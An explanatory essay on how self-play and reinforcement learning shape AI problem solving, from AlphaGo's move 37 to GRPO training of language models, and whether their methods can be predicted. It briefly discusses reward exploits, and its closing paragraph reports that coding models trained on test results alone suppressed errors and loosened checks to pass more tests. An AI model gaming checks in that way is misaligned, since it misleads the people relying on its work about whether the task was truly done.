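# How AI agents trained by self-play and repeated trial solve problems, and whether their solutions can be predicted

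## How self-play works and what it means to predict a solution

Self-play trains an AI system by having it play against copies of itself or set tasks for them. It is one of a family of methods in which a system learns from the results of its own attempts. These methods have produced programs that beat the best human players at Go, and much of the skill that language models now show in mathematics and programming. Such training does not require solutions to resemble human ones. The best-known example of an unusual solution is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, and the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Google estimated that a human player had a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing that move.

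The question of whether anyone can predict how such a system will approach a problem now extends well beyond board games. Landymore (2026) reported in *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved ...* that in September 2026 mathematicians were still trying to understand a nearly incomprehensible proof about the equations of fluid flow. The proof came from OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that work through a task by taking actions, such as running code, and reading the results.

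### Learning from examples and learning from results

A program can learn tic-tac-toe from human examples. Its designers collect thousands of positions from games between good players, each paired with the move the player made, and adjust the program until its choices match theirs. It will then play roughly as those players did, bad habits included, because nothing in the examples marks a habit as bad.

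Learning from results needs only the rules and the final score. A simple version keeps a table with one number for each position, an estimate of the chance of winning from there. Won positions get 1, lost and drawn ones get 0, and all the rest start at 0.5. As the program plays, it moves the number for each position a little way towards the number for the position that followed:

V(earlier) ← V(earlier) + α × [V(later) − V(earlier)]

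Here V is the number in the table and α is a small fraction, say 0.1. Suppose position A leads to position B, and B leads straight to a win. After the first such game, B rises from 0.5 to 0.55, but A stays at 0.5 because B was still at 0.5 when the program updated A. In the second game, A rises to 0.505. Over many games, the credit for winning spreads backwards to the moves that prepared the win. The program usually picks the move that leads to the highest number, but it occasionally tries another at random, since otherwise it might miss a better move. It may learn to set double threats without being taught, because positions with double threats led to wins.

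This is reinforcement learning, training that makes actions more likely when they led to reward and less likely when they did not. The reward is a number that scores a result, here 1 for a win. The policy is the rule the system uses to choose actions, which Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines as a function that gives the probability of each possible action in every situation. Go has far too many positions to list these probabilities in a table, so the policy is a neural network, which can respond sensibly to a new position because it has trained on similar ones.

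A learner also needs an opponent, and self-play supplies one. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as a system's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. So the opponent improves as the learner does. By DeepMind's account, AlphaGo first studied thousands of expert games and then played thousands more against versions of itself. Its successor, AlphaZero, used no expert games. It began with the rules and completely random moves, played millions of games against itself, and trained for about 9 hours to learn chess and 13 days to learn Go (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018, *AlphaZero*).

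AlphaZero's network guides a tree search, which looks ahead by trying possible moves, the replies to them, and so on, and comparing the positions reached. Such trees grow very fast. With 30 possible moves in every position, looking four moves ahead (two by each side) gives 30⁴, or 810,000, lines of play. The network reduces how many lines need to be searched by identifying promising moves and estimating how good the resulting positions are. AlphaZero examined about 60 thousand chess positions per second, compared with roughly 60 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program it played.

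Language models start from human examples. A base model has learned only to predict text, from an enormous amount of it, mostly written by people. Developers then often add reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward, which an automatic check gives for something like a correct answer or a passing test. Suppose a model writes sixteen answers to an algebra problem and four are right. Training makes the text of those four more likely and the text of the other twelve less likely. Because the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, a clumsy solution gets the same reward as an elegant one.

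Whether the algebra example counts as self-play depends partly on how the term is defined. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of AlphaGo-style methods in other fields, notes that the term is intuitive for two-player games but has no accepted definition for single-player tasks. It seems clearest to reserve it for cases where copies of the system supply the opponent or the task, and to call the algebra example just reinforcement learning.

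Unlike a Go program, many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A transcript records this reasoning, along with any actions an agent takes and their results. It can show a method in progress, but the written reasoning may not match the computation behind the answer.

### How people solve problems

An observer needs an account of how people solve problems before calling a solution unlike a human one. The most influential account comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who from the 1950s onwards studied people while also writing programs. *Human Problem Solving*, their summary of the theory as it stood in 1970, describes a person working on a puzzle as searching a "problem space". Each point in the space is a state of knowledge about the problem, each step leads to another point, and solving the problem means finding a path to a point that contains the answer.

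People search slowly, taking one step at a time, visiting around ten states a minute, and holding only a few items in short-term memory. Even a space of a few thousand states is in practice too large for them to search fully, so they must rely on heuristics, rules of thumb that reduce the number of candidates considered but risk missing the best one. In their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976), Newell and Simon reported that chess grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches, while chess programs of the time sometimes explored a million.

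The Tower of Hanoi shows the contrast with exhaustive search. Discs of different sizes sit in a pile on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the whole pile to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a disc on a smaller one. Each disc can be on any of the three pegs, and the discs on a peg must be in order of size, so n discs allow 3ⁿ arrangements, which is 81 for four discs and 243 for five. An exhaustive search lists every arrangement reachable in one move, then every new one reachable in two, and so on until it reaches the goal. A computer can do this easily, and the path it finds is certain to be the shortest. Yet Simon and Newell observed that most people find the five-disc version very difficult.

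People usually solve the puzzle by some form of means-ends analysis. They look for the largest difference between the present state and the goal, pick an action that would remove it, and, if something blocks that action, make clearing the obstacle a new goal. In the five-disc puzzle, the largest disc is on the wrong peg and cannot move because four others sit on it. Those four must first go to the spare peg, which is the same puzzle with one disc fewer. If M(n) is the number of moves for n discs, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, which gives 2ⁿ − 1, or 31 moves for five discs. A person who understands this passes through 32 of the 243 arrangements and never considers the others.

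Few people see it at once. *Cognitive Modeling*, a university lecture (Goldwater, 2010), describes a 1979 study in which Yuichiro Anzai and Simon followed one person through four attempts at the five-disc puzzle. On her first attempt, she did little more than avoid undoing her last move and avoid moving the same disc twice in a row. By the third she was using nested subgoals, and on the fourth she treated stacks of discs as single units. One subject is weak evidence about people in general, but the study shows that a person's strategy can change within a few attempts at one puzzle.

 

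Much of this evidence comes from asking people to think aloud and analysing the record, which is the human counterpart of an agent's transcript. Ohlsson (2012) writes in *The Problems with Problem Solving* that psychologists abandoned this way of identifying strategies as the field declined in the early 1990s.

Heuristics govern where a person looks for a solution, and Simon used a separate idea, satisficing, to describe when the person stops looking. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, he described a decision maker who has an aspiration for how good an option should be and takes the first one that meets it. Someone selling a house who wants 300,000 dollars accepts the first offer of at least that much, without working out whether a better one might come. The aspiration can rise when good options are plentiful and fall when they are scarce. In the Tower of Hanoi, a satisficer who only wants to move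 the pile stops when it is across, even if that took 60 moves and 31 would have been enough.

Simon and Newell traced several of these habits to the limits of human memory. Chess players, for instance, follow one line of play, then return to the starting position and follow another. Keeping a list of promising positions and jumping between them is more efficient, but it takes more memory than people have. They wrote that a system without such limits might solve problems "in quite different ways". But they also argued that the better a solver adapts to its task, the more its behaviour depends on the task and the less on its own inner workings, so two very different solvers may end up doing the same thing.

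### The result, the strategy, the next move and the kind of failure

An observer can try to predict a system's result, its strategy (the general method it uses), its next move, or the kind of failure it is prone to. How much knowing one of these helps to predict another depends on the task. Anyone who knows that a solver uses the nested method on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi can write down all 31 moves in advance, but knowing a chess player's strategy isn't enough to predict most of their moves.

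A prediction about a game's result has to specify whether the agent will win or only avoid losing. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, winning 155, losing six and drawing the rest. A forecast that it would not lose would have been right 994 times, but a forecast that it would win would have been right only 155 times.

AlphaZero's strategy was also fairly consistent. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who analysed thousands of its games with Natasha Regan, found that across a very wide range of openings it restricted the opponent's pieces and gave up material early for long-term gains. This is an expert's judgement, published in DeepMind's own announcement, and Sadler reached it after seeing the games, which is easier than deducing a style from the training method. An observer who knows the style can reasonably forecast a sacrifice in the next game,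 but it is harder to predict which piece AlphaZero will give up and when. In shogi, or Japanese chess, the champion Yoshiharu Habu noted that AlphaZero moved its king to the centre of the board, against accepted theory and into apparent danger, and remained in control.

People can predict the kind of failure a system is prone to even when they can't predict the losing move. Sadler remarked that conventional engines make few obvious mistakes but can "drift" in positions that offer nothing concrete to calculate. An opponent who knew only this could steer the game toward such positions. A blind spot is a kind of situation in which an otherwise strong system reliably fails. A reward exploit is a different kind of failure, in which the system earns its reward without doing what the designers intended.

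A solver's individual moves can sometimes be predicted from the structure of the problem. Simon and Newell gave people the sum DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit and D is 5. There are 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits, yet solvers worked them out in roughly the same order, starting with T = 0. They did so because the right-hand column is 5 + 5, which gives T, and each new digit narrows down another column. An observer who understood the sum could have predicted much of that order knowing only that the solver worked from the most constrained column.

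Strategy, however, has surprised specialists. In their Turing lecture, Newell and Simon granted that nothing in theory ruled out good chess by brute-force search, but judged it much less promising than it had once seemed. The conventional engines that later overtook human champions relied largely on such search, examining tens of millions of positions per move and evaluating them with handcrafted rules.

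It is also possible to predict a solver's result correctly without knowing how the solver will reach it. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, wanted a theory to both predict a solver's performance and explain the processes behind it. Simon and Newell later illustrated the difference with a spectator at a magic show, who can predict that a rabbit will come out of the hat without understanding the trick.

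There are three views about how self-taught systems solve problems and whether their solutions can be predicted. One is that training on results leads a system away from human methods, because it rewards whatever works and people have found only part of what works. Another is that language models keep to human methods, because they start as base models trained on human text and reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what is already there. The third is that an observer who knows a system's goal and level of skill can predict the result even if every move is a surprise. The first two views disagree about strategy, and comparisons of transcripts with human problem solving are direct evidence on that question. The third view is about results and could be true whichever of the other two is right.

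## The view that self-play leads away from human methods

### The argument from the limits of human data

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, makes the historical argument for this view in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He reviews 70 years of AI research and finds the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of a subject into their programs, which helped at first, but progress then stalled and others overtook them with general methods that used far more computation. Sutton writes that two methods, search and learning, seem to keep improving as computation grows, and he counts self-play as an important case of learning. When a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, many computer-chess researchers objected that people did not play that way.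 Sutton thinks they were wrong to want a program that did, and he prefers agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

This argument is mainly about which methods produce strong programs, and it doesn't settle whether those programs will play differently from people. A strong program might rediscover what people know and apply it with fewer mistakes. Sutton went further in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), written with David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo. They argue that imitation can bring a system to a competent human level at many tasks but probably can't take it past that level in many of the important ones. New theorems and technologies are missing from human data because no human has found them yet. A system that acts and observes the results produces its own data, which improves as the system does.

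Rewards that depend on human opinion impose a similar limit. If an expert scores each proposed action before its consequences are known, a good action that looks bad gets a low score. Training then makes that action less likely, and the agent "cannot discover better strategies that are underappreciated by the human rater". A reward that depends on the outcome, such as winning the game, avoids this limit.

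Silver and Sutton extend the argument to reasoning. They think it very unlikely that human language is the most efficient medium for thought, and expect systems that learn how to think from experience to find better ones. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal, computer-checkable language. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by trial and error. They report that it proves theorems quite differently from human mathematicians, but they don't describe the difference, so the example is weaker evidence than the Go and chess games, which anyone can replay.

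"Welcome to the Era of Experience" also imagines agents trained on the human reasoning of earlier periods. An agent trained on reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by appeal to spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. Getting past each way of thinking took experiments. This seems right, but people ran those experiments. The example therefore supports the claim that experience leads beyond the methods people hold at a given time, but not the stronger claim that it leads to methods people would never reach.

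Silver has acted on the stronger claim. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, trains agents with no human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by Sequoia Capital, one of its investors. Silver and Sutton accept that systems that move away from human data and human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

A Go player has around 250 legal moves at each turn, and a game lasts around 150 turns, so there are roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible lines of play. Sarah Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell University, finds in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026) that AlphaGo's design combined fairly standard parts. The original paper, *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), describes four stages.

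The first was imitation, in which DeepMind trained a policy network to predict the moves humans had made in about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an online server. The network was right on 57% of positions not used in training, compared with 44% for the best earlier program.

The second stage was self-play. A copy of the imitation network played more than a million games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The new network beat the imitation network in more than 80% of their games. Without search, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time. An earlier network trained only by imitation had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

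Next, DeepMind trained a value network to predict the winner from a given position. The self-play network played another 30 million games against itself, and the value network learned from one position in each. DeepMind used only one because successive positions in a game differ by a single stone but share the same result, and when it trained the network on whole games, the network memorised results instead of learning to evaluate positions.

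The last stage was the tree search AlphaGo ran during a real game. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows promising moves until it reaches a position the search has not yet evaluated. AlphaGo estimates the chance of winning from there by averaging the value network's prediction with the result of a very fast play-out to the end of the game. It then updates the running average of every move on the path with this estimate. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move the most simulations passed through.

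This search used moves suggested by the imitation network, even though the self-play network was the stronger player. The researchers tried both and found that the search did better with the imitation network, presumably because people consider a varied set of promising moves while the self-play network had concentrated on a single best one. So AlphaGo first searched the moves that strong human players would have considered. In its 2015 match against the European champion Fan Hui, it also evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue did when it beat Kasparov at chess in 1997. The researchers called this "perhaps closer to how humans play". That is fair as a comparison with Deep Blue, though AlphaGo still examined far more positions than the hundred or so branches that Newell and Simon reported for grandmasters.

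### How search changes the policy

AlphaGo Zero, which came out in 2017, used no human games. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes its design. A single network looks at a position and produces both a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The program runs 1,600 simulations before each move of a self-play game. Afterwards, training adjusts the network to reduce this quantity for each position:

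(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

Here z is the final result of the game, v is the network's forecast of it, p(a) is the probability the network gave to move a, and π(a) is the share of the search's visits that went to that move. (The full formula also has a small penalty on large network weights.) The first part improves the forecast. The second brings the network's probabilities closer to the visit shares, so the moves that the search favoured become the network's first suggestions. The next search starts from these better suggestions and can find even better moves. AlphaZero learned in the same way. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* describes a training run in which, after every 1,000 training steps, the researchers updated the network that played the games.

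Whether this loop can ever find a move that the network considers absurd depends on how the search divides its visits. At each position, it follows the move with the highest score under this rule, which *AlphaDDA*, a paper on adjusting AlphaZero's strength, sets out:

score = Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average estimate of the chance of winning after move a in position s. P(s,a) is the prior, the probability that the network gave the move before any search. N(s) is the number of visits to the position, N(s,a) is the number of visits to the move, and c sets how much the search explores. The second term is a bonus that is larger for moves with a high prior and for moves with few visits so far.

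Suppose there are only two moves, a favourite with a prior of 0.99 and an outsider with a prior of 0.01. Both start with a value estimate of 0.50. The favourite's estimate stays at 0.50, while the outsider's rises to 0.60 once the search tries it. With c set to 1, the scores change as follows.

| Visits to favourite | Visits to outsider | Favourite's score | Outsider's score | Next visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
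| 10 | 0 | 0.7846 | 0.5316 | Favourite |
| 50 | 0 | 0.6373 | 0.5707 | Favourite |
| 99 | 0 | 0.5985 | 0.5995 | Outsider |
| 99 | 1 | 0.5990 | 0.6500 | Outsider |
| 99 | 17 | 0.6066 | 0.6060 | Favourite |

The search first visits the outsider after 99 visits to the favourite, whatever the value of c. It then visits the outsider seventeen times in a row. After that it alternates between the two moves but visits the outsider increasingly often, so the outsider ends up with about 1,200 of the 1,600 visits, a share of about 0.75. Training raises the outsider's prior from 0.01 towards that share. Even if the prior only reached 0.20 at first, the next search would try the outsider after four visits to the favourite instead of 99.

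The loop depends heavily on the value estimates. If the first visit to the outsider had returned 0.45 instead of 0.60, the search would not have tried it again until about visit 400. If the network's estimates are wrong for a kind of position, the search can therefore leave a good move mostly untried for a long time.

For a move with a prior of 1 in 10,000, the same calculation gives a wait of about 10,000 visits, so a search of 1,600 simulations would never try it under this rule alone. But if the favourite's estimate drops to 0.45 while the untried move keeps its starting estimate of 0.50, the wait falls to fewer than 400 visits. So the rule should produce very unusual moves mostly in positions where the usual ones turn out worse than expected.

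It is less clear how a network stores what so much search finds. Eric Jang, who trained in neural networks for robotics, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had always found it mysterious that a ten-layer network could replace such a deep simulation of the game. A move the network now suggests immediately may rest on many earlier searches, but the network keeps no record of what each one found.

### Move 37

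The move that surprised Lee Sedol was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects firsthand accounts, including one from Silver, who was in Seoul for the match. Silver explained that Go players learn to play a shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. Some players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake.

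Lucas Baker, who knew both Go and the program well, was explaining the games to colleagues in DeepMind's London office. Marc Lanctot, who was in the room, recalled that Baker paused, tried to work out the reason for the move and said he would not expect it in a human game. The group then spent an hour or two unsure how the game would go. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and eventually lost the game. AlphaGo won the match 4–1. Lee said he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine for calculating probabilities but changed his mind when he saw the move.

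As Dean explains, the 1 in 10,000 estimate for move 37 came from the imitation network. That network predicted the moves of strong online players and was right 57% of the time. Nobody had counted how often people played such a move in similar positions, and there is little data for checking such a small probability, so the exact number is probably unreliable. But the commentators almost unanimously said that no human would play the move, which broadly agrees with the estimate.

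The same network supplied the priors for AlphaGo's search, so the move probably started near the bottom of the search's list. AlphaGo rescaled the network's probabilities before using them, so the move's prior in the search may not have been exactly 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo had enough computing power to make thousands of visits before trying the move. The version that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 processors, and each processor thread could complete around 1,000 fast play-outs a second from an empty board.

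Someone who knew only how people play would have had almost no chance of predicting move 37, but running AlphaGo's search on the same position would probably have ranked it first. The 1 in 10,000 figure measures how unlikely a human was to play the move, though it is easy to misread as the chance that AlphaGo would play it.

Move 37 also complicates the claim that human data limits a system. AlphaGo had learned from human games, and its search initially favored moves that humans were likely to play. It could still choose other moves because its value network had learned from self-play which positions led to wins. This suggests that a system trained on human data can depart from human play, as long as it judges moves by something other than human opinion.

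DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that the move signalled that the techniques were ready for real scientific problems. One move is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. Silver's account of AlphaGo Zero in the same collection is better evidence about strategy, because it covers a whole period of training. Go players have developed standard sequences for the corners of the board, called joseki, over thousands of years. During 40 days of self-play, AlphaGo Zero found the joseki that people use, and later replaced some of them with sequences that people did not know.

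AlphaGo Zero moved towards human methods before moving away from them. For part of its training, someone who knew human joseki could presumably have predicted many of its corner sequences, but fewer later on. Dharna and colleagues also describe learning programs that settled on a strategy people already knew. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. Programs designed to take account of how their opponent learns arrived at tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and betraying only after a betrayal. This fits Simon and Newell's argument that a well-adapted solver's behaviour depends mostly on the task. In a small game with few good strategies, people and programs are likely to find the same ones. Go gives a learner far more room to keep improving after it has found everything people know.

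### Unfamiliar play in chess, poker and Stratego

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) includes a game against Stockfish that shows the early sacrifices Matthew Sadler noticed in AlphaZero's chess. AlphaZero offered a pawn on move 7 and was two pawns down by move 20, with two bishops against two knights as its main compensation, but it won on move 70.

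Silver and Sutton say that AlphaZero discovered "fundamentally new strategies" for chess and Go. But the pawn offer in this game was an old human idea, known as the Polugaevsky Gambit after the Soviet grandmaster Lev Polugaevsky. AlphaZero's play seems to have been unfamiliar in how regularly it made such trades and how long it waited for a return. That is still a difference in strategy, but a person could describe it in ordinary chess terms.

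Poker offers a similar case. Pluribus, a program that beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, used overbets, which are bets larger than the pot, and made them much larger. Libratus, an earlier program that beat top players in two-player games in 2017, had also made them. Noam Brown, who led the work on Libratus, recalled in an interview that with 100 dollars in the pot, a person might bet between 25 and 100 dollars, or 150 if feeling adventurous, while Libratus would sometimes bet around 10,000. A professional holding the second-best possible hand might then take five minutes to decide whether the program had the best one or was bluffing.

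Professionals knew about overbets but associated them with weak players who bet everything for no good reason. They were unfamiliar with how well overbets worked when made with the right mix of strong hands and bluffs. At the end of each day, the researchers gave the professionals a log of every hand Libratus had held, including those that would normally have stayed hidden. The professionals still lost, so seeing a large sample of the program's past decisions was not enough for them to work out how to beat it.

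These departures may follow a pattern. Dharna and colleagues note that reinforcement learning favours whatever has the highest average reward, while people often give extra weight to the worst case. Suppose one plan scores 10 half the time and 0 the other half, and another always scores 4. The first averages 5, so training favours it, but a cautious person may well choose the second. Their clearest case is Diplodocus, a program for a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players can't talk to each other. Playing as Germany, it built mainly fleets, which cannot defend the country's land borders, and relied on France not to attack. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, suspected that experienced players could improve their average results by copying this, but he disliked the idea of losing a game that was otherwise going well. Diplodocus had also learned from human play, so this difference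 can appear even when a program learns partly from people. An observer who knew about the difference could have predicted that the program would take more risks than experts do, but not that it would build mainly fleets as Germany.

The most recent case is Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's Flag. A piece's identity stays hidden until it battles an enemy piece, and there are more than 10³³ possible arrangements. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that learned from 163 million games of self-play and no human games. One network learned to arrange the pieces and another to move them. A third learned to guess the opponent's hidden pieces, so the program can test each candidate move against many likely arrangements before choosing.

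Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, and won 15, drew four and lost one. Niemeijer had three weeks and knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and use it repeatedly. Other players later won only two of 40 games against it at the 2025 world championship.

Players told the developers that Ataraxos often put valuable pieces near the front and its Flag in a back corner, which people consider hard to defend. It avoided some common bluffs but made others that people consider far too risky, and some of its gambles struck players as arrogant. It was also more willing than people to accept an early draw when playing on looked unfavourable, so it did not always take more risks. These are players' impressions, not measurements. They mostly concern options that people already knew and had judged to be poor,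 as professionals had judged the overbet. The developers expected people to play very differently from self-play, so they trained the network that predicts hidden pieces in a way meant to help it handle positions that self-play rarely produces.

Stratego also limits prediction in a way that Go does not. Gabriele Farina, the senior researcher on the project, said in Zewe's *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (2026), "The more you bluff, the more your opponent expects it." A good player therefore has to bluff unpredictably, and Ataraxos picks its moves at random according to probabilities it calculates. Even someone with a complete copy of the program could often give only the odds of each possible next move.

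### What the case needs

All of these programs had exact rules to learn from. A tree search requires the position that follows each move, and in Go the rules determine it. DeepMind later relaxed this requirement with MuZero, which learned to plan in Atari video games without being given the rules. But MuZero could still practise in the games themselves, which responded to every action exactly as they would in a test.

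They also needed fast simulation. At 1,600 simulations a move and around 150 moves a game, AlphaGo Zero ran about 240,000 simulations for every game of self-play. Ataraxos used a simulator designed to handle roughly 10 million board updates a second, and its training took one week on 16 specialised chips. If people played 163 million games of Stratego one after another at half an hour each, they would need about 9,300 years. Sokota and colleagues expect their approach to be practical where someone can build a fast and accurate simulator, which rules out many real decisions. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that physical experience takes time, and give the example of a new drug, which still needs lengthy trials.

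Each game also has a clear winner. This matters because a self-taught system departs from human judgement only where something else can show that the judgement was wrong. In Go, the final score can do that. For a business plan or an essay, the reward usually has to come from human opinion or from a measurement that only partly reflects what people want, and a system can learn to exploit that measurement.

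Silver and Sutton concede that the earlier game-playing agents did not move from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones. They propose building rewards from measurements of the world, combined under a user's guidance. An agent helping someone get fit might learn from heart rate, sleep and step counts, and the user's feedback could gradually correct how it combines them. This could work for some goals, but it brings human judgement back into the reward, and a person's fitness takes months to change, whereas a simulated game of Go takes seconds.

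Among the more useful tasks, formal mathematics is the most like Go. A proof checker applies exact rules, takes little compute and accepts or rejects each proof, which helps to explain why Silver and Sutton chose AlphaProof as their example. Many programming tasks with automatic tests are fairly similar to Go too. Language models now train on both kinds of task but, unlike AlphaGo Zero, they start from human examples.

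## The view that language models keep to human methods

Most current agents are language models that began as base models trained on human text, and the case that they keep to human methods rests on this origin. When such a model first attempts a task, it tends to write a solution like a person's. Training then reinforces the attempts that succeed. If nearly all the attempts use human methods, nearly all the successes will too, and the model will get better at those methods without finding others.

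*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, illustrates how much training comes before reinforcement learning in a current agent. Xiaomi first trained the larger of its two models on 30 trillion tokens (the words and word fragments that language models read and write), mostly from text such as web pages, books, papers and code. It then trained the model on records of agents carrying out tasks, then on a small set of worked examples, and finally with reinforcement learning. That last stage raised the model's score on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, from 58.4 to 72.6, so the model could already do more than half of what the test measures before reinforcement learning.

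Developers commonly train agents by imitation first and then by reinforcement learning. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding agent whose developers did this in each of five areas, then combined the results in one model. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes an agent that went through pre-training, imitation and reinforcement learning.

### How training chooses what to reinforce

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes writing an answer as a long series of moves. Each move is the next token, chosen in a situation made up of the question and everything the model has written so far. In the simplest version, the only reward comes at the end.

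Xiaomi trained its models with a widely used method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, a checker scores them, and GRPO compares each score with the rest of the group:

advantage = (score − group's mean score) / group's standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. Training makes the tokens in an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change.

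Suppose a model writes eight answers and only one is right. The right answer scores 1 and the others score 0, so the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The right answer's advantage is (1 − 0.125) / 0.33, or about +2.65, and each wrong answer's is about −0.38. Other results give different advantages:

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
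|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalise |

A rare success therefore has a much larger effect than a common one. But if every answer in a group fails, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. Xiaomi filters out these groups and groups in which every answer succeeds.

A method that never appears in the model's attempts gets no advantage, so training cannot reinforce it, however good it is. Xiaomi's models made 16 attempts at each task. A method that the model uses once in 10 attempts has an 81% chance of appearing among those 16. The chance falls to 15% for a method used once in 100 attempts, and to 0.16% for one used once in 10,000.

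AlphaGo Zero's tree search got around this problem by giving each move a bonus that grew while the search explored other moves. GRPO has no such bonus and samples answers from the model's own probabilities. A method can still become more likely on problems where it was never sampled, because the same network handles every problem. A model that learns to check its work on easy problems may start checking it on hard ones too. But this is a side effect, and nothing steers it towards methods the model hasn't tried.

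### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known early test of this kind of training was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain that they skipped the usual imitation stage because they suspected human reasoning patterns might limit what the model explored. They trained a base model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and rewarded it for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format.

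The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, as it increasingly checked its results, reflected on its reasoning and tried alternative approaches, although nobody had given it examples of this. At one point in training it suddenly began to use the word "wait" far more often. In one algebra problem it stopped partway, wrote that it had reached an "aha moment" and went back over its steps.

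Guo and colleagues describe this as a model developing advanced strategies by itself, and no one did demonstrate the strategies during reinforcement learning. But the base model had probably read many examples of them, because people also stop to check their work and try another approach, and they write about doing so. Guo and colleagues credit the base model with "substantial potential for complex reasoning", which they unlocked with hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computation. Reinforcement learning seems to have mostly changed how often and how persistently the model used familiar habits, much as AlphaZero made a known kind of chess sacrifice unusually often.

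The size of the run also limited which unusual methods training could have picked up. DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers. A general habit that appeared in one answer in 10,000 would have turned up about 500 times, often enough for training to strengthen it. Each question came up only 1.6 times on average, which gives about 26 answers per question, so an equally rare idea that helped with only one question would almost certainly never have appeared.

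### How far the AlphaGo analogy holds

Language models and AlphaGo Zero are both rewarded according to their results and learn from their own attempts, and each round of training changes the attempts they make in the next. Xiaomi's models made about 25,000 attempts per round, each 110,000 to 150,000 tokens long.

Developers can't easily train a language model without first training it on human text. AlphaGo Zero could begin with random moves because even a game between two random players has a winner, so its first games already contained some information about which moves were better. But random text almost never contains a correct answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, far more than there are lines of play in Go. A model that wrote at random would fail every time, so every advantage would be zero. Training on human text brings the model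 to the point where some of its attempts succeed.

Formal mathematics and much of programming also have exact rules, but office work is harder to simulate. Xiaomi built local imitations of business software, including error messages, and had AI agents fill them with files and records. An agent that practises on these imitations could learn habits that fail in the real software.

Scoring is also less reliable than in Go. Tests for a program can miss something the task requires, or reject a solution that works. To find such mistakes, Xiaomi had a coding agent attempt each programming task four times and a second agent check whether the test results were correct. During training, grading used 12.7% of the larger model's computation. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, concludes that checking an agent's behaviour is often a bigger obstacle to training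 than the agent's ability. Guo and colleagues found it hard to build a dependable reward for tasks such as writing, so they relied on human-annotated examples and kept reinforcement learning short.

When scoring is imperfect, developers have a reason to put human standards back into the reward. For most of its programming tasks, Xiaomi used a grading agent to rank the solutions that passed the tests. The agent ranked solutions higher if they made small changes and followed the conventions of the existing code. Models trained without it increasingly added speculative code, suppressed errors and loosened checks to pass more tests. This supports the view that rewarding results alone leads models away from good human practice. It also shows that developers may prevent this, so agents may keep to human methods partly because their developers reward them for it.

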